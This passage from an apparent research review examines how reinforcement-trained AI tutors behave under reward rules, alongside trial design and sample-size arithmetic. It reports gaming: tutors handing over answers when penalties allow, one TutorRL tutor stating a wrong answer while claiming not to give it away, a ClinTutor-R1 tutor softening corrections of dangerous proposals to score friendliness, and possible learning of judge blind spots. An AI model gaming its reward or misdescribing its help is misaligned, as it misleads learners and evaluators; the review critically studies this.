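Training also changed how the tutor taught. With the largest model, explanations fell from 18.5% to 3.9% of the tutor's moves, and supplied answers from 15.5% to 2.2%. Requests that the student justify a step rose from 9.0% to 21.8%. The reward did not explicitly include justification, but a student who writes out its reasoning has more to reread during the test.

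Requests for independent work, the last stage of fading, fell to zero. These requests help on later problems, but each of EDUARDO's training conversations covers only one problem and ends with the test, so making them earned the tutor no extra reward.

A tutor that asks a good guiding question every time, instead of handing over the solution, could satisfy a minimum-demand rule in every exchange and still leave the pupil dependent on its questions. To detect this, a developer could compare how much help the tutor gives on a pupil's first and fifth problems of the same kind. If the developer then rewards any reduction in help, the tutor may withdraw it on schedule from pupils who still need it. The developer therefore also has to check whether the pupil succeeds with less help.

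Hallmark (2026), in *PedagoReLearn*, describes a simpler simulation with a similar omission. The tutor could teach, quiz or review, and its learners never forgot anything. The tutor earned a point for each correct quiz answer, lost a point for each step and received 500 points when the learner mastered everything. Once the tutor was trained, learners reached mastery in about 25 steps instead of 37. It quizzed slightly more than a fixed schedule would (36% to 39% of moves, against 33%) and reviewed slightly less.

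Hallmark treats this as a drift towards short-term performance. But the shift is small, and quizzing is a form of retrieval practice, so it isn't obviously bad teaching. Review has little purpose for learners who can't forget, so a developer who wants a tutor to space its reviews has to train it on learners who forget.

### TutorRL's adjustable penalty

EDUARDO's predecessor, TutorRL, left the tutor's words visible during the test, so it needed a penalty to discourage giving away answers. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, used the formula

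reward = student's success rate − penalty,

subtracting the penalty only when a language-model judge rejected the conversation for giving too much away or for poor tutoring style. They trained tutors with different penalties.

| Penalty | Rise in student's success rate (percentage points) | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
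| 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

A penalty below 1 can still leave handovers worthwhile on hard problems, so it deters them least when the student is struggling most. Suppose hints would bring the student to a 40% success rate, and telling it the answer would bring it to 100%. With a penalty of 0.5, telling earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and hints earn 0.4. If hints would bring the student to 70% instead, they would earn 0.7, more than telling.

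With a penalty of 1 or more, a rejected conversation can't earn more than an accepted one. The remaining handovers must come from conversations the judge wrongly accepted, or from habits that training hadn't yet removed. The rates also don't fall steadily as the penalty rises, which suggests they vary a good deal between training runs.

The researchers also tried a stricter version, in which any rejected conversation received a fixed negative reward regardless of the student's success rate. A penalty of 1 cut handovers from 18.4% to 5.3%, but it also cut the gain in the student's success rate by about half, to 12.6 points. EDUARDO also uses this kind of fixed penalty, but with a different test.

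One of TutorRL's conversations shows how a tutor can appear to follow a rule while breaking it. In the problem, a person means to square a number but presses the square-root key and gets 9, and the student has to find what the answer should have been. The tutor, trained with a penalty of 0.75, says it would have been 81, adds that "we're not giving the answer away", and asks the student for the answer. The student says 81, and the tutor praises the student for working it out independently.

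In this conversation, which Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present as an example of good guidance, the tutor stated its answer before asking for it, and the answer is wrong. The number entered was 81, whose square is 6,561. The conversation could pass a check for encouraging language and a final question, but it would fail a check on who first stated the answer. EDUARDO's correctness condition should catch the mathematical mistake.

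Handover rates also depend heavily on how handover is defined. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave away the solution in 29.3% of conversations. Macina and colleagues reported 93% for the same model. Macina's group used a stricter rule, which counts naming a key method too early, and the two studies probably also used different judges and tutor instructions. Developers who report a handover rate should therefore publish the judge's instructions too.

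A very low rate of giving away solutions can also be a problem. One version of Google's LearnLM, a model designed for teaching, gave away the solution in only 0.9% of the TutorRL test conversations, but the student's success rate rose by just 4.3 points. Some of the larger rises came from telling the student the answer, so comparing them with LearnLM's is unfair to LearnLM. Even so, LearnLM may have given the student too little help.

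### ClinTutor-R1's two shortcuts

The same trade-offs appear in medical teaching. *ClinTutor-R1* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutor trained to lead groups of students through simulated ward rounds, in which they examine a patient's case and work towards a diagnosis. Early versions of the reward went wrong in two ways.

When the reward emphasised whether the group reached the correct diagnosis, the tutor learned to reveal it early, which took over the students' reasoning. When the reward emphasised friendliness, the tutor sometimes softened or avoided a correction after a student had proposed something dangerous. A measure of student effort alone would not have caught this second problem, because the students were still doing their own reasoning.

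The final reward scores several aspects of teaching separately and adds a veto. A reply that contains a serious factual or safety error, or lacks the required structure, earns −15 regardless of its other scores. The veto applied to 8% to 12% of replies early in training and to fewer than 2% later. He and colleagues interpret this as the tutor learning what the veto penalizes. But the rate would also fall if the tutor had learned which errors the judge overlooks, so it needs an independent check.

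Scoring safety and teaching separately helped show the veto's effect, much of which a single overall rating would have hidden. Without the veto, the tutor's average safety score on one set of cases fell from 8.26 to 6.92 out of 10, while its teaching score barely changed, from 8.33 to 8.30.

The veto doesn't cover revealing the diagnosis. Asking an open question instead of giving the answer is an ordinary scored item, so the tutor can lose points on it and make them up on other items. ClinTutor-R1 therefore has a minimum for safety but only a target for student thinking. He and colleagues don't report how often the final tutor still reveals a diagnosis early.

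### Evidence from real learners

In all these cases, the tutors learned to give away answers while training on simulated students. Later tests involving people are less informative. In one, 200 medical students tried ClinTutor-R1 and rated it 8.61 out of 10 on average, slightly above the 8.42 for OpenAI's o3, but the study didn't measure what they had learned. Macina and colleagues had their tutors write the next reply in recorded conversations between human tutors and learners, but no learner received those replies.

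Older systems taught real pupils while pursuing convenient goals. *ADVISOR* (Beck et al., 2000) describes software that learned how to teach within AnimalWatch, a tutoring program. Its goal was to reduce the time pupils spent on each problem, and it did so in a grade school. A tutor could save time by teaching more clearly, but also by choosing quicker activities or giving away more of the answers. The time saved doesn't show which of these happened, or whether pupils learned more. The result is therefore an example of a tutor optimising a proxy, but not proof of reward hacking.

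In 2014, Mandel and colleagues trained a program to choose activities in an educational game so that players would complete more levels. Players completed more levels with the program than with a random order or one designed by an expert. As with AnimalWatch, the result shows that the program met its goal, but not whether players learned more.

Training of this kind can help real learners. Among trials published by the end of 2018, 11 of 14 on tasks such as memorising foreign vocabulary found that a trained schedule beat the alternatives. In most of the successful trials, the designers had built in a psychological model of how people remember and forget. There were no such clear successes in trials where topics depended on one another, as they often do in school subjects.

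In two experiments with a fractions tutor, simulations overestimated how well a teaching policy would work. Researchers chose the first policy using a single model of student learning. They chose the second because several different models predicted it would beat the usual lessons, but real students did no better with it. These students differed from those whose records the researchers had used to build the models, and the problems came in a different order.

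It is still sensible to test a tutor on several simulated students, because a trick that works on only one of them is easier to spot. But the simulated students may all share a mistake, and none of them gets tired or tries to avoid effort as real pupils do. If the developer keeps training the tutor on pupils' ratings after release, some pupils' preference for easy answers will become part of the reward. The developer therefore needs to repeat the checks on real conversations after each round of training, using a judge that had no role in the training.

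## Testing whether the rule protects learning

Developers can check whether a tutor follows the rule by reading its conversations. Finding out whether the rule helps people learn takes a different kind of study, and few researchers have run one. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, reviewed 88 studies of conversational tutors. Of these, 77 judged the quality of the teaching in some way, but only ten measured what people learned, and only one tested transfer or delayed retention. Many of the others did not aim to show learning.

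*Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) tests whether a programming tutor at the University of Washington Bothell follows its limits on help, but does not claim that the limits affect learning. The software sets a maximum level of help for each reply, on an eight-level scale from encouragement to a full solution. After several rounds of fixes, no reply in the final test exceeded its maximum. But the "students" were scripts, and each test had only about two dozen turns. Even if those turns were typical, 24 replies without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 12%.

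*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which pupils satisfied a strict rule without clearly learning more. The experiment involved more than 6,000 pupils in Tennessee middle schools, some of whom had to answer three questions in a row correctly before they could move on. The rule raised the share who got three in a row right by 28.7 percentage points. In the first exercise, pupils under the rule completed about 4.6 more questions than pupils without it but got only 1.2 more right. On a test a week later, the rule alone had produced no clear gain.

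The researchers also randomly gave some pupils an AI tutor that withheld answers. Among pupils under the three-in-a-row rule, those with the tutor scored about three points higher a week later on the first topic they had practised. That result is only marginally significant and rests on a single test question, but it suggests that pupils under a demanding rule need good help.

### A trial of the threshold

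The most direct test is to compare three groups of learners who use the same tutor with different thresholds. With no threshold, the tutor solves 3x + 5 = 20 for any pupil who asks. With a low threshold, it asks for one attempt at each step and then shows the step. With a high threshold, it gives hints until the pupil has failed three times. The language model, the interface and the tutor's access to correct solutions must be the same in every group. Otherwise, differences in these could explain the result, as they could in the Turkish trial.

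Pisan plans a similar trial, with one group using the strict tutor, one using a version that may explain everything, and one with no tutor. It would show whether withholding explanations helps, but not whether a lower threshold would work as well. *Do Gains from Generative AI-Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?* (2026) comes closer to varying the demand. For seven weeks, one group got recall questions that adapted to their answers, another got a fixed series of recall questions, and a third used the same AI agent without having to recall anything. All three had the same number of sessions at the same times, so spacing can't explain any difference between them.

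Everyone should then take an unaided test at least two weeks after practice, and preferably another some months later. Someone has to supervise these tests, because unsupervised scores can improve even when retention has fallen. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compared mathematics questions that AI can easily answer with questions that it can't. After ChatGPT's release, retention on the questions AI can easily answer fell relative to the others in supervised tests. It rose in unsupervised tests, where the odds of a correct answer grew by 85%.

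The test should also include a topic that the pupils didn't practise. Oreopoulos and colleagues randomly chose which topics each pupil worked on, then tested everyone on both sets. Pupils with the AI tutor did no better on the matching question they hadn't practised, so their advantage on the practised one probably didn't come from already being stronger at mathematics.

A trial like this measures the effect of a setting. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that researchers randomise the interface and only partly observe who does the thinking. If pupils with the high threshold type nonsense three times to get each step, a disappointing result is weak evidence about the value of effort. The researchers should therefore rate a sample of conversations from each group to check that the settings changed how much work the pupils did. They shouldn't compare pupils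 who worked hard with pupils in the same group who didn't, because those pupils chose how hard to work.

### Learners who leave

A high threshold can appear to work because it drives weak learners away. Suppose each group has 50 pupils who would score 40 and 50 who would score 60, so the average is 50. If the rule teaches nothing but 20 of the weaker pupils quit and skip the test, the average for the rest is

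(30 × 40 + 50 × 60) / 80 = 52.5.

The rule seems to have added 2.5 points. Losses on this scale are common. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* describes a British trial of Medly in which 38% of the physics pupils who took the first test missed the last one.

Researchers can avoid this problem by also testing the pupils who quit and comparing everyone by the group they started in. Oreopoulos and Low did this in their two-year trial of Khanmigo. Pupils left the remedial classes when their scores improved, so counting only those who remained would have excluded some of the tutor's successes. Oreopoulos and Low kept the leavers in the sample. When they tried dropping the leavers, the remaining Khanmigo pupils had noticeably lower starting scores than the remaining comparison pupils, although the full groups had been well matched.

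This choice also affects which number a supplier advertises. Khanmigo's gain of 0.06 to 0.08 SD is the effect of being assigned to it, while the estimated effect of a full year of active participation was 0.14 SD. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan calls the second "the number I want to anchor on". That estimate is legitimate, and he explains what it means. But some pupils in a school that buys the program won't take part, so the smaller figure is the better forecast of the school's gain.

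Researchers also have to find out whether pupils moved to other tools, because the tutor's logs don't record this. They can anonymously survey pupils in all three groups about which other chatbots they used and for what. If the high-threshold group did most of its homework with a chatbot that gives answers more readily, the trial still measures the effect of a school adopting that threshold, but not the threshold's effect on pupils who keep using the tutor.

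### How many learners a trial needs

The usual formula for the number of learners in each of two groups is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²,

where d is the smallest effect worth detecting, in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the conventional 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. For 0.2 SD, this is 2 × 7.84 / 0.04 = 392 learners per group.

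Schools often assign whole classes, which makes the trial much larger. Classmates share a teacher and tend to score alike, so each extra pupil from the same class adds less information. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. If it is 0.15 and classes have 25 pupils, the trial needs

1 + (25 − 1) × 0.15 = 4.6

times as many learners. That is about 1,800 per group, or 73 classes, and 219 classes for all three thresholds.

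Software can avoid this by assigning each pupil separately at login, as Oreopoulos and colleagues did, but a pupil with the strict tutor can then copy from a neighbour whose tutor gives answers. Adjusting for a good pretest also helps, cutting the 392 to about 200 if pretest and final scores have a correlation of 0.7.

Using three groups also requires a larger sample. Researchers who compare every pair have three chances of a false positive, and a standard correction for this raises the required sample size from 392 to about 524. If the effects of the low and high thresholds differ by only 0.1 SD, detecting that difference takes four times as many participants.

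### Finding harm to a smaller group

A rule can raise average learning while harming some learners. If it raises learning by 0.2 SD for 80% of learners and lowers it by the same amount for the other 20%, the average still rises by 0.12 SD. To detect the loss, a trial needs 392 learners from the smaller group in each arm. Because that group is 20% of learners, each arm needs 1,960 learners in total.

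A class of 25 has about five such pupils. If the trial assigns whole classes, the multiplier for these pupils is only 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.15 = 1.6, but the trial still needs about 126 classes per arm to measure the effect on them, compared with 73 for the average effect.

Showing that a rule affects two groups differently requires an even larger trial. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), a post on a statistics blog, considers a trial split evenly between two kinds of people. Researchers estimate the effect on each kind from only half the learners, and subtracting one estimate from the other combines their errors, so the margin of error is twice as wide as for the average effect. If the difference between the two effects is also only half as large as the average effect, detecting it as reliably takes 16 times as many learners, because the margin of error must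 shrink to a quarter of its size.

| What the trial has to detect | Learners per arm, assigned individually |
|---|---|
| An average effect of 0.2 SD | 392 |
| A loss of 0.2 SD in a group that makes up a fifth of learners | 1,960 |
| A 0.1 SD difference in effect between two equal halves | 6,272 |

A trial with 392 learners per arm would have about an 11% chance of detecting the difference in the last row. So when a supplier reports "no significant harm" to disabled learners, the sample may have been too small to detect harm. A fifth of each arm is 78 learners, and with groups of that size and no measured difference, the margin of error still includes a loss of 0.31 SD.

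Even Oreopoulos and Low's trial, with 53 groups of pupils and thousands of test results, could rule out only large differences between kinds of pupil. About 27% of its comparison sample had a special-education designation and about 10% had dyslexia. A supplier that wants to know about these pupils will probably have to recruit more of them or combine several trials that use the same test.

### SafeTutors as a cheaper test

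The SafeTutors benchmark, published in March 2026, tests tutors without learners. Hazra and colleagues divide the ways a tutor can undermine learning into 11 categories and 48 narrower risks. Their cognitive category includes doing the learner's thinking and failing to make the learner recall anything. Other categories cover misplaced trust, lost motivation, poor fit to the learner's level, help with cheating, and false information.

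The researchers began with about 500 questions each in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They used these questions to produce 3,135 single requests and 2,820 conversations of five to eight turns. In one conversation about the price of socks, the student first asks for an explanation, later says "just tell me the answer, please", and finally asks the tutor to do the whole problem.

For the ten openly available models, the average failure rate in the cognitive category for physics rose from 73.6% on single requests to 85.9% in conversations. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, the only closed model, rose from 49.7% to 92.2% in mathematics. The paper says every model failed more than 60% of the time in at least five categories on single requests, but in its table, GPT-5-mini's failure rate exceeded 60% in at most three categories in any subject. Larger models didn't reliably fail less often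 than smaller ones.

The benchmark's headline result, a rise from 17.7% to 77.8%, is narrower than it sounds. It covers only the "pedagogical relationship" category, which consists of excessive trust in the AI, loss of control over one's own learning, and emotional attachment. Much of the rise could also come from the scoring, because a conversation fails if the tutor slips at any point. If a tutor failed 17.7% of the time on every turn, independently, its failure rate over five turns would be

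1 − (1 − 0.177)⁵ = 62%,

and over eight turns it would be 79%. The tutor would not have become any worse as the conversation went on. Scoring can't explain every change, however. Failures involving false information became much rarer in conversations, falling from 60.5% to 11.9%.

Three language models judged each reply, and the majority decided. To check the models' judgments, two doctoral students with teaching experience rated 900 single replies and 300 conversations from three of the tutors. The paper reports a kappa of 0.76, which is good agreement, but doesn't make clear whether that agreement is between the two students or between the students and the models.

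SafeTutors also scores whether the student "learns more" during a conversation, but developers should ignore this score because the student's lines were written in advance and can't improve in response to good teaching. The highest score, 13.08, went to Mistral-7B in mathematics, where it had a cognitive failure rate of 96%. The benchmark is more useful for testing whether a tutor gives in under pressure and whether an update has made that more likely. The models it tested are well behind today's, so its failure rates shouldn't be used to predict those of a tutor now on sale.

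### Simulated students

A simulated student at least responds to what the tutor says, but it is hard to make a capable language model convincingly bad at algebra. *StudentSim* (2026) calls this the "competence paradox", in which the model's knowledge and tendency to be helpful override the instruction to know less. Teachers who have tried these simulations complain that the students are too attentive, too articulate and emotionally flat.

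Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, measured the problem using real online mathematics tutoring. They gave models the start of a conversation, asked for the student's next message and compared it with what the student had written. Real students' messages averaged about four words, while those from one GPT-4.1 version averaged 11. When a tutor suggested entering an answer, the real student wrote "yes", while one model wrote "Yes, thanks — I'll enter D."

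A simulated student's mistakes matter more than its conversational style. When the real student had made an error, models told only to act like a student made the same error about 1% to 3% of the time. Training on real conversations raised this to between 5% and 8%. Even a model given a summary of what the student was about to do matched the error only 19% of the time. Nobody should expect a perfect match, since a real student might also answer differently on another day. But the models that were only prompted also answered correctly too often, which would make a high threshold look safer than it is.

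*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that researchers must specify what a simulated student knows and how teaching should change it. For testing a threshold, the most important behaviour to reproduce is how students respond when the tutor refuses to help. A developer would need evidence that simulated beginners get stuck, guess and give up about as often as real ones do at each threshold setting. A simulation that matches how hard pupils find different questions may still fail this test.

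These limits are especially serious when simulated students have disabilities. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) examines whether simulated students with ADHD profiles behave consistently over time. Consistency is necessary, but a model can also portray a stereotype consistently. Disabled learners should try the tutor before release, because they may find problems that no simulation would reveal, such as an answer box that rejects dictated text.

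Simulated students are still useful for finding faults that are worth fixing whatever the results of a later trial. Pisan's scripts, which cost less than a dollar per run, showed that the tutor had named the exact bug in a student's program and that an early version was revising 43% of its replies to honest requests for help.

### Short tests with real learners

Short experiments with people fill part of the gap. In *StudentBench*, students took a test, spent an hour with a tutor and then answered new questions in the same session. A developer could compare three thresholds this way in a few weeks. But an immediate test could lead the developer to reject a threshold that would have helped, just as students scored higher on an immediate test after rereading than after recall.

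The British trial in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* used an even quicker design. When a pupil got the first question in a unit wrong, the platform opened a tutoring session and randomly chose the kind of tutor. Researchers could use the same method to vary the threshold between sessions and measure how the pupil does on the next problem. They couldn't tell which threshold led to better exam results, because each pupil would have experienced several.

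A sensible order is to first use scripts to find leaks, then ask teachers and a varied group of learners to find unreasonable refusals, and then run a short experiment to discard settings that clearly fail. The expensive trial is needed only for the remaining settings.

### What to monitor after release

An update to the tutor can change which threshold works best. To check for this after release, a supplier could, with the school's agreement, keep a small, randomly chosen group of learners on a different threshold from the rest and give both groups the same unaided test each term. If the gap between their average scores changes after an update, the supplier knows that the old evidence no longer applies.

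The English standards already expect reports on offloading. A supplier also needs to know how often learners fail the same step repeatedly, how often they stop mid-problem and don't return, and how well they perform without the tutor. The supplier should report these results separately for beginners and more advanced learners, grouped by a test taken before the course began. If it grouped learners by their current level instead, those who improved would move into the advanced group and make the beginners' results look worse.

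Disability needs the same attention, but one "disabled" category would combine pupils with little in common. A blind pupil and a pupil with ADHD may have trouble with different parts of the rule. Schools can hold the sensitive records and send the supplier only totals, combining data from several terms when numbers are small. They should act on repeated credible complaints from a few pupils without waiting for statistical significance.

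The school and supplier should agree in advance on what would make them change the rule. The table gives reasonable starting points, though no study has tested them as a set.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Beginners repeat the same error and do better on unaided tests with a lower threshold | Lower it for beginners on that topic |
| Learners do well in practice and badly alone, and the tutor is supplying steps they should practise | Fix any breaches first, then test a higher threshold |
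| A higher threshold improves delayed scores, even counting those who quit, with no sign of serious harm to any group | Raise it where the trial took place |
| Disabled learners leave more often or struggle to submit an attempt | Accept other kinds of attempt, and exempt learners who still can't use the tutor |
| A large enough trial finds no worthwhile gain over having no threshold | Remove it for that kind of exercise |
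| The gain disappears when the researchers include learners who quit | Lower it and test again, or remove it |

### A checklist for judging a supplier's claim

A school or parent can judge a supplier's claim that its tutor "preserves productive struggle" by asking whether the evidence includes a delayed test and a fair comparison. If either is missing, the tutor may still be good, but the supplier doesn't know whether the rule is the reason.

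1. What must a learner do before the tutor supplies a step? Ask for the written rule, and for examples that only just pass and only just fail.
2. Which skill does the rule protect, and does the threshold change for beginners?
3. Did real people take part in the tests? Simulated students and ratings of conversations can't establish learning.
4. Did learners take a supervised test without the tutor at least a week after practice?
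5. What was the comparison? Only the same tutor without the rule, or with a different threshold, can isolate the rule's effect.
6. Does the main result count everyone who started, and how many in each group missed the final test?
7. How large a loss does the margin of error still allow?
8. How many beginners and disabled learners took part, and what happened to them?
9. How many learners switched the rule off, stopped using the tutor or went to another chatbot?
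10. What happens when you try it? Ask for the answer five times, then make the same honest mistake five times. The tutor should hold out in the first case and change its approach in the second.
11. Has the model or the rule changed since the study, and which tests did the supplier repeat?
12. What result would persuade the supplier to lower or remove the threshold?
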